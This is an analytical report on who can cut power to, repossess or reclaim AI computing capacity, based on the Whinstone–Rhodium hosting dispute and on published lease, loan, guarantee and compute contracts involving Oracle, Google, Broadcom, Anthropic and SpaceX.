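Whinstone, a subsidiary of the bitcoin company Riot Platforms, runs a large site on leased land at Rockdale. Rhodium, another bitcoin miner, kept its machines in two of the buildings and had invested about $150 million there. The most detailed account of their dispute is the *Interim Order on Phase 1 of Motion to Assume Executory Contracts* (2024) from the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas.

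Rhodium had hosting contracts rather than a lease like CoreWeave's. Under them, Whinstone supplied space and electricity, mostly at a fixed price for ten years. Two later contracts gave Whinstone a share of Rhodium's revenue and let Whinstone suspend service if a payment was still overdue three business days after notice. The companies had 25 contracts between them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April 2023 | Whinstone demands about $13.6 million, mostly unpaid revenue share |
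| 2 May 2023 | Whinstone sues in Milam County, Texas |
| September 2023 | The court sends the dispute to arbitration |
| 27 November 2023 | Whinstone sends a termination notice and cuts the power |
| 5 December 2023 | A judge hears Rhodium's request for an injunction, and later orders Whinstone to restore power |
| January 2024 | Whinstone cuts power to one building again, and an emergency arbitrator later orders it to restore power and access |
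| March 2024 | An appeals court overturns the injunction |
| 22 April 2024 | Whinstone sends a second termination notice |
| 24 August 2024 | Rhodium files for bankruptcy and asks to keep its contracts |
| 16 December 2024 | The bankruptcy court rules that neither notice ended the contracts |
| 28 April 2025 | Riot announces that it has completed a settlement |

Whinstone first cut Rhodium's power one business day after losing its attempt to keep the case out of arbitration. The hearing took place eight days later, so Rhodium's machines may have been off for more than a week. Whinstone cut the power again in January, after a spill of cooling fluid, while the injunction was still in force. Rhodium got that power back only after a two-day hearing before an emergency arbitrator.

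The appeals court dissolved the injunction protecting Rhodium because its wording was too vague to meet Texas rules, but the court did not rule that Whinstone had been right to cut the power. The arbitrator then confirmed that the injunction would stay in force until at least June 2024, when the court's decision would formally take effect.

The bankruptcy court rejected Whinstone's case for termination. Whinstone had calculated its revenue share as if Rhodium's holding companies owned all of the businesses that ran the machines, but outside investors owned much of them. Using the correct method, Whinstone's own expert found that Rhodium owed less than $200,000, which was less than 2% of the sum in the notice. Rhodium had also overpaid by about $1.5 million in 2021. The court held that a notice demanding far more than the customer owes doesn't properly identify the default, so it can't end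 the contract.

The second notice listed many more complaints, including the spills. The court found that Rhodium had paid for the clean-ups and that the spills weren't serious enough to justify termination. Whinstone's operations manager had written that it wasn't reasonable to stop production for every spill. Other complaints failed because Whinstone had never given proper notice of them, or had blamed one Rhodium company for another's contract.

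The ruling decided only whether the contracts had survived. It awarded Rhodium nothing for the time its machines were off.

Riot ended the dispute by buying Rhodium out. MT Newswires' *Riot Platforms Enters Non-Binding $185 Million Agreement to Acquire Rhodium Encore Assets* (2025) lists the price as $129.9 million in cash, $49.0 million in Riot shares and the return of a $6.1 million deposit. The bankruptcy court approved the settlement in April 2025, according to ElevenFlo's *Rhodium Encore Riot Settlement Drives Liquidation Plan*. Riot took over Rhodium's property at the site and 125 megawatts of power capacity, and the hosting contracts ended.

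The price makes sense given how cheap Rhodium's electricity was. A Rhodium witness testified that it cost roughly $33 less than the market price, presumably per megawatt-hour. For 125 megawatts of constant use, that discount would be worth:

125 MW × 8,760 hours × $33 ≈ $36 million a year

The fixed-price contracts had about five years left, so the discount alone could have been worth around $190 million to Rhodium, before adjusting for the fact that the savings would arrive over time. Whinstone therefore had a strong financial reason to want the contracts ended, whatever it thought of the spills. Riot eventually paid about as much as the remaining discount was worth, about 17 months after Whinstone first switched the machines off.

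Like Rhodium, SBI Crypto was a customer that fought Whinstone in court. It sued over a hosting arrangement at Rockdale that ended in 2021, and Riot settled for $20 million after a trial began in February 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Riot Settles SBI Crypto’s Bitcoin Mining Hosting Dispute for $20M* (2026).

### What carries over to an AI campus

The gap between physical and contractual control also exists under a lease. Crusoe's staff could presumably shut down an Abilene building in less than a second, while Oracle would need days to get an order from a judge or arbitrator. If Abilene's chips lose $17.5 million in value a day, as estimated earlier, eight days without power across the whole campus would waste $140 million. If Oracle's lease excludes indirect losses, as CoreWeave's does, Oracle might recover only part of its costs from whoever wrongly cut the power.

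Safety is a more plausible reason for a sudden shutdown than unpaid rent. Liquid-cooled AI servers can leak, for example, and a building operator must be able to isolate a dangerous fault without waiting for legal advice. It can be hard to tell a real emergency from a pretext. A lease can help by defining an emergency, limiting the shutdown to the affected equipment and requiring the operator to restore power once the danger has passed.

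Whinstone's mistakes about which company had signed which contract could easily recur, because AI campuses have many project companies. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) describes how CoreWeave reorganised two of its other Ellendale leases in March 2026. CoreWeave itself now leases two of the four halls in Building 2, and its project company leases the other two. Unless the contracts link the two leases, a default on one wouldn't necessarily let the landlord end the other.

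The contracts are much less alike. A clause in Whinstone's contract let it suspend service after three business days. CoreWeave's landlord has no such right in the published text and has promised not to reduce the electricity supply. Rhodium knew the difference, because the *Amended and Restated Datacenter Lease* (2022) it had with Temple Green Data at its other Texas site, in Temple, included a quiet enjoyment clause.

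Large AI tenants also have more bargaining power than Rhodium did. Whinstone's parent mined bitcoin itself and could use the capacity it recovered. Crusoe and its partners depend on one tenant for all the rent from eight buildings, and they borrowed heavily to build them, so cutting Oracle off would hurt them almost immediately. They would have more reason to end the lease if market rents rose far above what Oracle pays. Crusoe had little trouble finding a new occupant for the expansion that OpenAI declined, so a landlord in that position might look for a breach that would let it terminate the lease.

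OpenAI is in a weaker legal position than Rhodium was, at least against the company that runs the building. Rhodium had contracts with Whinstone and could ask a judge to enforce them. Under CoreWeave's lease, the landlord has obligations only to its tenant, not to the AI labs whose models run in the building. If Oracle's lease has the same standard clause, OpenAI would probably have to rely on Oracle to go to court if Crusoe wrongly shut down a building.

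## What powers do lenders and guarantors gain when a payment is missed?

A missed payment can let lenders demand their whole loan back and take over the company that owns the buildings or the chips. It can also let a guarantor take over the tenant's lease. Neither has much reason to switch off the machines, because an idle campus earns nothing to repay the debt. The contracts that companies have published are mostly designed to find someone else to pay.

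Abilene's loan agreements are not public. The most revealing public document is one that Google signed in August 2025 for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, where Google guarantees the rent of the AI cloud company Fluidstack. If Fluidstack misses a payment, Google can make the payment or take over the lease. In some circumstances, it can instead pay a fee that ends the lease and makes Google a part-owner of the landlord.

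### Why campuses have project companies

A bank that lends to a project company has to judge only one campus, its lease and its costs, rather than everything the developer does. If the developer fails, its other creditors normally can't claim the campus. If the campus fails, the developer normally loses only what it put in or guaranteed.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors lend money for a building before it exists because a tenant has signed a lease to pay rent for years once it does. The stronger the tenant's finances and the longer the lease, the more a project company can borrow.

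Abilene fits this pattern, with Oracle's long lease supporting the construction loans. Besides the $2.3 billion loan for the first two buildings, JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for the other six, according to Coen's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development*. The two loans total $9.4 billion, or 63 percent of the joint venture's $15 billion. TechSpot puts the loans at $9.6 billion. The remaining $5.6 billion or so is presumably the investors' own money, which they would lose before the lenders lost anything.

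Neither Oracle's rent nor the interest rate is public, but other deals give a rough idea of both. The bitcoin company Hut 8 has leased 352 megawatts in Texas to a financially strong tenant for 15 years and expects to earn about $655 million a year from it, The Energy Mag reports. That is $1.86 million per megawatt. Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* puts the interest on loans for two other Oracle campuses at 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, the usual benchmark for dollar loans. If the benchmark is 4 percent, the rate is 6.5 percent. Applied to Abilene's 824 megawatts of computing equipment, these figures give:

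- Rent: 824 MW × $1.86 million ≈ $1.53 billion a year
- Debt service (interest and repayments): $9.4 billion at 6.5 percent, repaid evenly over 15 years ≈ $1.0 billion a year
- Rent ÷ debt service ≈ 1.5

On these assumptions, the venture would collect about $1.50 for every dollar it owed. That margin depends heavily on the rent. CoreWeave pays $100 per kilowatt a month at most of its sites with the developer Core Scientific, according to The Energy Mag's *$737M Revenue vs. $6M Free Cash Flow* (2026). At that rate, Abilene's rent would be about $990 million, slightly less than the debt service. CoreWeave also helped pay for construction at those sites, so the two rents aren't fully comparable.

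The calculation also treats the debt as a 15-year loan. Construction loans usually last only a few years, and the borrower then has to replace them with longer-term debt. The joint venture will probably have to refinance about $9 billion, and lenders can set new conditions then.

### Lancium owes money to different lenders

Lancium has its own debt, a $600 million financing that it closed in October 2025 and planned to spend first on the Abilene campus. Wilson (2025), in *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development*, names Santander as the only underwriter and the administrative agent, the bank that deals with the borrower on behalf of all the lenders. Wilmington Trust's lawyers, Mintz (2026), say Wilmington is the collateral agent, which means it holds the lenders' claims on whatever Lancium pledged.

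Nobody has said what Lancium pledged to its lenders, but the Abilene land and substations are obvious candidates. If Lancium pledged them and then defaulted, its lenders could take over the land under Oracle's servers even if Oracle and the joint venture had paid every bill.

A non-disturbance agreement would protect the ground lease in that case, and JPMorgan very likely asked for one before it lent billions against buildings on someone else's land. The power supply may need separate protection. If Lancium's lenders took over the larger substation, the buildings would still depend on it, and an agreement to respect the ground lease might not cover who maintains the transformers.

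### What lenders control before and after a default

Lenders to a project company have a say in how it runs long before anything goes wrong. They usually have the powers in this table, although loan agreements vary.

| Subject | Before a default | After a default |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Approve or refuse changes that would weaken it | Collect the rent in the landlord's place |
| Cash | Route the rent through controlled accounts | Keep the money and cut off the owners |
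| Debt | Limit further borrowing | Demand the whole balance at once |
| Buildings | Restrict a sale or a second mortgage | Foreclose, or ask a court to appoint a manager |
| Ownership | Demand repayment if control changes | Take the company's shares and replace its managers |

One example is the published loan contract for the Abernathy campus in Texas. In December 2025, the project company Flash Compute borrowed $1.3 billion at 7.25 percent by selling notes to investors. TeraWulf owns 50.1 percent of Flash Compute's parent, and Fluidstack, the tenant, owns the other 49.9 percent.

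Flash Compute may not hold assets or do business unrelated to the campus. The contract also limits its borrowing, payments to its owners, asset sales and dealings with affiliated companies. If control of the company changes, it must offer to buy the notes back at 101 percent of their face value.

The Abernathy contract bars the borrower from modifying certain agreements. In a loan that depends on rent, these normally include the lease. So if Fluidstack asked for a lower rent during a bad year, Flash Compute might need the noteholders' approval to agree.

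Lenders control the cash even more closely. The contract sets up a lockbox, an account that receives money before the borrower can spend it, and a "cash waterfall", a fixed order for paying it out. A typical waterfall pays operating costs first, then the lenders, then a reserve for future debt payments, and the owners last. Flash Compute must also offer half its excess cash to the noteholders, according to Yahoo Finance's *TeraWulf and Fluidstack joint venture plans $1.275B secured note offering*.

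A lender that controls the accounts might be able to withhold money for repairs and for keeping the servers on, but it would damage its own collateral. Most payment waterfalls therefore put operating costs first.

After a default, lenders can usually "accelerate" the debt, which means demanding all of it immediately. TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of notes for Lake Mariner allow this, according to a filing reproduced on edgar.tools. Few project companies could repay that much at once, so in practice acceleration can lead to foreclosure or a negotiated takeover.

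Hundreds of investors may own the notes, and they have to act together. The Abernathy contract has sections on control by a majority of noteholders and on limits to individual lawsuits. Such clauses usually let holders of more than half the debt direct the trustee, here Wilmington Trust, and stop a single holder from immediately suing on its own. Because investors can sell the notes, an institution that bought a little over $650 million of them could direct the lenders' response to a default, but it would have no say over the servers while Flash Compute kept paying.

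### What Google promised at Lake Mariner

The rights at Lake Mariner pass down a chain of companies:

**Somerset → Brookings → Akela → Fluidstack → Fluidstack's customers**

Somerset Operating Company, the landowner, leases 43.5 acres to Terawulf Brookings, which subleases the land to another TeraWulf subsidiary, Akela Data. Akela owns the data center buildings and leases them to Fluidstack. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity and for deploying and operating the equipment.

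Google designs the chips that Anthropic plans to use in these buildings, tensor processing units (TPUs), so it benefits when Fluidstack opens more space for them. Google is neither a landlord nor a tenant here, but in August 2025 it signed a recognition agreement with Akela and Fluidstack for each of the first two buildings.

The agreements covered up to $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, just under half of the $3.7 billion that TeraWulf expected from the two leases over ten years. In return, Google received the right to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares for one cent each, a stake of roughly 8 percent.

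Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reports that lenders placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner notes. The rating agencies still classed the notes as junk bonds, though near the top of that category. Google's backstop for each building starts only when that building's lease starts, so it doesn't protect lenders if TeraWulf never finishes the building. Google did pledge its share rights to the construction lenders until the lease starts.

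Google has since made similar arrangements elsewhere. Epoch AI counts five campuses where Google supports Fluidstack's rent, with a combined $15.2 billion of debt and 1,428 megawatts of capacity. That is about $10.6 million of debt per megawatt, close to Abilene's $11.4 million. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) describes a $16 billion package for a Texas campus with Anthropic as its main customer, where Google again backs the senior debt, which is repaid first.

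### A missed payment, day by day

If Fluidstack fails to pay its rent, Akela can't try to end the lease until it has told Google in writing. Day 0 is the day that notice arrives.

Google has until day 15 to say that it will pay. It then has 30 days from receiving a correct, itemized invoice to send the money, so an invoice that arrives on day 15 is due by day 45. If Google meets both deadlines, the missed rent doesn't count as a default, and Fluidstack stays on as tenant. This is a cure right, which Google may use or ignore. (Akela has to submit the invoice through Google's vendor management system, like any other supplier.)

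If Google doesn't offer to pay, the missed rent becomes a default once Fluidstack's own time to pay runs out. TeraWulf hasn't published that deadline, so the timeline below assumes it also falls on day 15. Akela must then immediately send Google a second notice. Google has 30 days to verify the default and decide what happens to the lease.

| Day | If Google offers to pay the rent | If Google makes no offer |
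|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice arrives | Notice arrives |
| 15 | Last day to make the offer; invoice arrives | Default begins; second notice arrives |
| 45 | Last day to pay | Last day to choose what happens to the lease |
| 60 | | If Google takes over the lease, last day to sign the transfer |
| 90 | | If Google lets the lease end, last day for Akela to bill it |
| 105 | | Last day for Google to pay that bill |

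If Fluidstack became insolvent, the 30-day period would start without the first 15 days, even if Fluidstack had paid its rent. But under CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale, insolvency alone isn't a default.

For the first 45 days, Fluidstack still has its lease, and its customers can keep working while the other companies exchange notices. No step in this timetable involves turning off a server.

The lenders may have to wait longer for their money. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025) puts the interest on Lake Mariner's notes at nearly $250 million a year, so about $71 million would build up over 105 days. A reserve account is meant to cover such gaps. Quartr's *TeraWulf (WULF) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) puts the income from Fluidstack's leases in normal times at $565 million a year after operating costs, more than twice the interest.

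### When Google must take over the lease

During the 30-day period Google has up to three options, and the circumstances determine which are open to it.

Google can always take over the lease. It then pays the overdue rent within 15 days of a correct invoice and replaces Fluidstack as tenant for the rest of the term, which lawyers call a novation. The transfer takes effect after 15 days even if one of the companies refuses to sign, so Fluidstack can't block it. Google isn't responsible for Fluidstack's earlier breaches, apart from the unpaid rent. It also gains a right to end the lease early, on terms that TeraWulf left out of its filing.

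Google can let the lease end only if the default happens after the first six years of the ten-year term, or if the equipment installed in the building can draw less than half of an agreed amount of power. In either case Google pays a termination fee, up to a maximum that declines over time on an unpublished schedule. The fee goes into an account that Google and Akela's lenders have agreed on, so Akela can't spend it on something else.

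In exchange for the fee, Google gets part of Akela:

**Google's share of Akela = fee paid ÷ total cost of the land development, building, equipment and financing**

If a building had cost $1 billion and Google paid a fee of $400 million, Google would own 40 percent. A fee of more than half the cost would make it the majority owner. Epoch AI reports that the fee goes towards the project's debt. Google could therefore end up owning much of an empty, powered building with much less debt, which would be fairly attractive to a company that needs data centers.

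The third option, available if Fluidstack has missed a payment but isn't insolvent, is for Google to delay its decision while paying the overdue rent and any later shortfalls. Akela must make reasonable efforts to recover the money from Fluidstack, including by suing, and pass it on to Google. If Fluidstack catches up completely, the default ends. If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or Google stops paying, the 30-day period resumes.

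Google must eventually take over the lease if the default comes during the first six years and the building is at least half full of equipment, unless Fluidstack recovers first. Google can't avoid this by failing to reply, because the agreement treats silence as a decision to take over when that is the only permanent option. If Google may also let the lease end, silence counts as a decision to do that.

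The six-year rule suits the lenders well. TeraWulf planned to deliver the buildings in 2026 and the notes mature in 2030, so a default in a well-filled building at any time before the notes mature would oblige Google to become the tenant. The lenders have less protection while Fluidstack is still moving equipment in, because Google may then choose to pay the fee instead.

For a breach other than missed rent, Akela must give Google at least 30 days' notice before ending the lease. Google may step in but doesn't have to.

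A Fluidstack bankruptcy could disrupt this timetable. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally stops a landlord from ending the bankrupt company's lease without the court's permission. Fluidstack could also ask to keep its lease, as Rhodium asked to keep its hosting contracts. Google's promise to pay should survive, since Google wouldn't be the bankrupt company. But a judge might delay Google's move into the building, or let Fluidstack stay if it pays what it owes.

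### What happens to customers with equipment inside

Taking over the lease would make Google the landlord of anyone whose equipment was still in the building. The agreement gives some protection to "strategic customers", whose contracts with Fluidstack for space and managed services require at least 200 megawatts. Anthropic probably qualifies, since Epoch AI attributes 378 megawatts at Lake Mariner to its deployment. If another company owns the equipment a strategic customer uses, the agreement protects that company instead.

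Google must offer to let a strategic customer keep using the space for up to 12 months, or until the lease's initial term ends if that is sooner. It may charge a commercially reasonable rent, but not for space that someone else is already paying it for. It also promises to keep other creditors' claims off the customer's equipment, to pay for damage its staff cause and to let the customer remove its machines. The two companies have up to a month to agree on the details, and the customer can remove its equipment during that time.

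Only strategic customers get this promise, and they can enforce it themselves even though they didn't sign the agreement. OpenAI is probably in a weaker position at Abilene, where it would likely have to rely on Oracle to enforce the lease. But 12 months is short compared with a ten-year lease, and the strategic customer would be negotiating with a rival AI developer that might want the building.

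The 12-month offer applies only if Google takes over. If Google lets the lease end, it gets up to 120 days rent-free to remove its own equipment. The agreement gives Fluidstack's other customers nothing similar.

Some equipment owners have separate protection. On the same day, Akela signed two more recognition agreements with unnamed "providers" of property for use in the buildings. These providers may also cure Fluidstack's defaults and, in certain circumstances, take over its leases. TeraWulf hasn't disclosed how their rights rank against Google's, which would matter if Google and a provider wanted the same building.

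### When a separate company owns the chips

Chips can be financed the same way. In June 2026, investors led by funds from the investment firm Apollo committed about $35 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google-designed TPU systems for Anthropic. A project company, AI XPV Platform, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses Anthropic's payments to repay the investors.

Cape Fear Advisors explains in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that the debt appears in the project company's accounts instead of Anthropic's. It also found that the guarantor, Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, refers to the user only as "a customer" in its official filing. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release.

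The investors hold three kinds of notes, with different protection if Anthropic stops paying:

| Notes | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6.0 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Quartz (2026) reports that Broadcom must cover whatever the A1 and A2 investors are still owed after a sale. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom's maximum exposure is $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of notes it supports. The difference may be because Anthropic will have repaid some of the early debt before the last racks arrive.

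Suppose all $34.5 billion were outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would receive the $20 billion, Broadcom would add $10 billion, and the B investors would get nothing. The B investors recover money from a sale only if it raises more than $30 billion, which is unlikely for used chips, so they would much rather someone took over the lease.

Broadcom would probably prefer that too, if it could find another user. Its exposure is large for a company of its size. Campbell and Pau, writing in The Information, call the backstop a risky way to increase demand for its chips, because Broadcom doesn't have Nvidia's financial resources. The backers want to support much more computing. Paul, Weiss' *Apollo Leads $35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV Platform* (2026) describes a platform that will support more than 20 gigawatts for leading AI labs through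 2028. According to Epoch AI, these labs include OpenAI.

The chips will sit in buildings that Fluidstack rents for Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped all its payments, Fluidstack might miss its rent as well, and Google could then take over the buildings while Broadcom took over the chip lease. Neither could run the machines without the other's cooperation, so they would have a strong reason to reach a deal. They probably could, since they already work together on TPUs.

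Other chip loans put the risk elsewhere. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a lease of up to $51.3 billion for GPUs that SpaceX will use. The lease relies on SpaceX's credit. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan relies on its contract with Meta. That loan is mostly non-recourse, meaning the lenders can claim the assets behind it but, with some exceptions, can't pursue CoreWeave for any shortfall.

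Such a loan can go wrong even without a missed payment. CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion in August 2026 for about five years, but the customer contracts behind the loan last about three years on average, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. Even if every customer pays on time until its contract ends, CoreWeave might have to find new users for three-year-old chips to pay off the debt. The lenders do have CoreWeave's own guarantee for this loan.

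### Would anyone really repossess a data center?

Lenders can legally take over a building or a rack of chips, but removing a paying user would usually cost them money. Repossession mainly changes who pays for the computers, and sometimes who uses them. It shuts the computers down only when no replacement can be found or the companies involved can't agree on one.

The cost of moving chips explains a lot of this. If $34.5 billion of TPU systems lost their value evenly over the five-year lease, they would lose about $19 million a day. Four months spent removing, shipping and reinstalling them would waste about $2.3 billion, not counting the cost of the work. The buyer would also need another building with enough power and cooling. It would make more sense to leave the racks in place and find a new user for the chips and building together.

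TPUs have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have software that runs well on them. Google is the most natural buyer. The Lake Mariner agreement already covers a similar purchase. If Google buys equipment that certain other companies keep in the building, Fluidstack must give Google four months to collect it.

Interest rates also suggest that lenders care more about who is paying than about the equipment. Cape Fear Advisors reports rates of 7 percent for the CoreWeave loan backed by Meta's contract and 12.3 to 16.9 percent for equipment loans to Fermi, a power and data center developer without comparable backing. The comparison isn't exact, because Fermi's loans pay for turbines and other equipment. In the Anthropic deal, investors wanted 2.75 percentage points more for the B notes than for the A2 notes. That gap reflects both Broadcom's support and the B investors'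 position as the last to be repaid.

Yahoo Finance reports that offering documents valued the Abernathy building at $1.36 billion, barely more than the $1.3 billion of notes. A forced sale at even a 10 percent discount would leave the lenders short. Google's credit support there is also $1.3 billion, according to Quartr, so lenders have good reason to look to Google before selling the building.

A lender could still use the threat of repossession to negotiate. It might agree to wait for its money in return for a higher interest rate, a larger reserve or a different building operator. The end user might notice only that its contract had become more expensive. Lenders don't need access to the servers to do this, and they would lose most of their influence if they shut the campus down.

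At Abilene, the effect on the computers would depend on which company stopped paying:

| Who stops paying | Who can respond | Likely effect on the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Its lenders, through Santander and Wilmington Trust | Keep running under a new landowner, if the ground lease and power supply survive |
| Joint venture | JPMorgan and the other construction lenders | Keep running while the lenders or a new owner collect Oracle's rent |
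| Oracle | The joint venture, then its lenders | Could stop, unless someone takes over both the lease and the servers |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Depends on their cloud service agreement |

Oracle's default would be the most dangerous. The construction lenders have a claim on the buildings, but Oracle probably owns the servers, so the lenders couldn't simply hand a working data center to someone else. They might end up with eight buildings that have excellent power connections but no chips. OpenAI could offer to pay the rent itself, but it would also need a deal with Oracle or Oracle's creditors to use the servers. No public document gives OpenAI the kind of right that Google has at Lake Mariner, and no outside company has publicly promised to back Oracle's rent.

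This risk is remote because Oracle is a large company with many other sources of income, but lenders have still worried about its borrowing. Blockspace's *Funding stalls for Oracle’s Michigan datacenter as Blue Owl bows out* cites a Financial Times report that lenders wanted stricter lease and debt terms for another campus that Oracle had agreed to supply to OpenAI. Blue Owl, Oracle's partner at Abilene, withdrew from that project, and its talks with lenders stopped.

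Refusing to lend more money is much easier than repossessing assets, because the lender still has the money and doesn't have to enter a building or go to court. After a default, lenders can also usually withhold any part of an existing loan that the borrower hasn't yet drawn. Investors in Anthropic's chip deal, for example, are releasing their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic defaulted that summer, the investors could probably withhold the remaining $10 billion or so, and the racks that money was meant to buy might never arrive.

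## Can the company that runs the chips take them back from an AI lab?

An operator can take its chips back if the contract lets it end the agreement, or if the lab breaks the rules for using them. SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic without giving a reason, but it apparently can't give the required 90 days' notice before January 2027. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is secret, though Oracle's accounts suggest that OpenAI, at least, can't leave as cheaply as SpaceX can. As far as is publicly known, both labs use these chips under cloud service agreements, so neither has a tenant's right to stay while a court settles a dispute.

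### How the SpaceX deal grew

SpaceX owns and operates two clusters of AI chips, Colossus and Colossus II, so Anthropic deals with it directly rather than through a separate cloud company. The two companies made their first agreements in May 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft share prospectus from June, describes about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs and a lower fee in the first two months. At the full fee of $1.25 billion a month, each GPU costs Anthropic roughly $3,850 a month, or $5.27 an hour. Neither company could give the required 90 days' notice of termination until three months had passed.

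The initial three months don't appear in the May version of the prospectus, which Willison quotes, but they were probably part of the deal all along. On 28 May Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice, which fits three months followed by a notice period.

The deal then grew quickly. By late September Reuters had seen a draft Anthropic filing that put the total at up to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The filing that Anthropic published on 26 October raised it to $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the two companies' accounts of the deal side by side:

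| | SpaceX's terms, June 2026 | Anthropic's terms, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity |
| Total | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| First chance to give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

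In its updated filing of 10 November, Anthropic kept the same total and still expected full delivery in December, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the first agreement could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. The filing gives only the months in which the non-cancelable periods end, so these dates assume that they end at the start of January and March. If they run to the last day of each month, the earliest end dates are 1 May and 29 June.

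Either way, most of the $120.5 billion is optional. Suppose one company gave notice at the first opportunity and both agreements ran until the end of May. From December onwards, Anthropic would owe:

6 months × $3.1 billion ≈ $19 billion

This is less than a sixth of the total. The rest depends on both companies choosing to continue, with about $9 billion at stake in each notice period.

The October terms protect Anthropic better than the June terms, under which SpaceX could have given notice in August and had the chips back by early November. For now, SpaceX can't end the deal without breaking the contract, unless the agreements contain another exit that neither company has disclosed.

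### SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find other users

The agreements themselves aren't public, because SpaceX concluded that it didn't have to file them, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) apparently agreed. American companies normally have to publish a contract if their business substantially depends on it. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements.

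SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the company didn't depend on them. If Anthropic left, they wrote, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier AI compute was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They added that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) reports that the letters became public on 13 July, a month after SpaceX's shares began trading.

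SpaceX has agreed to pay much more to exit other deals. Its compute deal with the coding company Cursor included an option to buy Cursor, and SpaceX would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had dropped that option.

The lawyers had an obvious reason to make redeployment sound easy, but other companies do want the chips. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 until June 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The AI developer Reflection AI also has a deal. Both contracts have similar exit clauses, so these customers are no more certain to stay than Anthropic is.

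Using the chips for SpaceX's own Grok models may be harder. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays in the data links and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Those problems matter most for training across several sites. They would matter much less to an outside customer using only Colossus 1, or to SpaceX if it used the site to serve finished models.

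The claim that SpaceX doesn't depend on Anthropic has also aged badly. A buyer that SpaceX calls "Customer B" provided 19.5 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5 percent in the third, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg reported in October that Customer B is Anthropic. By late November SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. That is a big jump from 34.5 percent, but the numbers roughly work for a quarter in which both customers pay in full:

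- Anthropic: 3 × $3.1 billion = $9.3 billion
- Google: 3 × $0.92 billion ≈ $2.8 billion
- Everything else, at the third quarter's level: about $9.5 billion
- Share from Anthropic and Google: $12.1 billion ÷ $21.6 billion ≈ 56 percent

SpaceX would need more than three new contracts the size of Google's to replace Anthropic. It could probably find users for the chips while compute is scarce, but finding them quickly at the price Anthropic pays would be much harder.

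### Musk's threat to reclaim the chips

Musk has given several reasons why SpaceX might want its chips back, the most ordinary being that it might need them. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said that SpaceX asked for the short term for this reason, and that the deal might continue at a higher or lower price, or end. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* reports that he also suggested SpaceX could pull back the capacity if compute became "super tight".

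He has also made a more unusual threat, that SpaceX may reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. It is unclear whether the contract includes a clause like this. SpaceX's public summary covers the fee, the term, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data. Anthropic's summary covers the spending and the exit dates. Neither mentions harm to humanity, but either could easily have left out a clause.

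Three things that sound alike in the news have quite different effects:

| | Leaving without cause | Suspending for a breach | Threatening in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason needed | None | A breach or danger that the contract describes | None |
| Notice | 90 days, after the initial period | Often short, sometimes none | None |
| Customer's payments | End with the agreement | Often continue | Continue |
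| Public evidence for SpaceX | Both companies' filings | None | Musk's statements |

From early 2027, SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice because Musk dislikes something Claude did, because Grok needs the chips, or for no reason. A clause about harm would matter if SpaceX wanted to act during the non-cancelable period or in less than 90 days.

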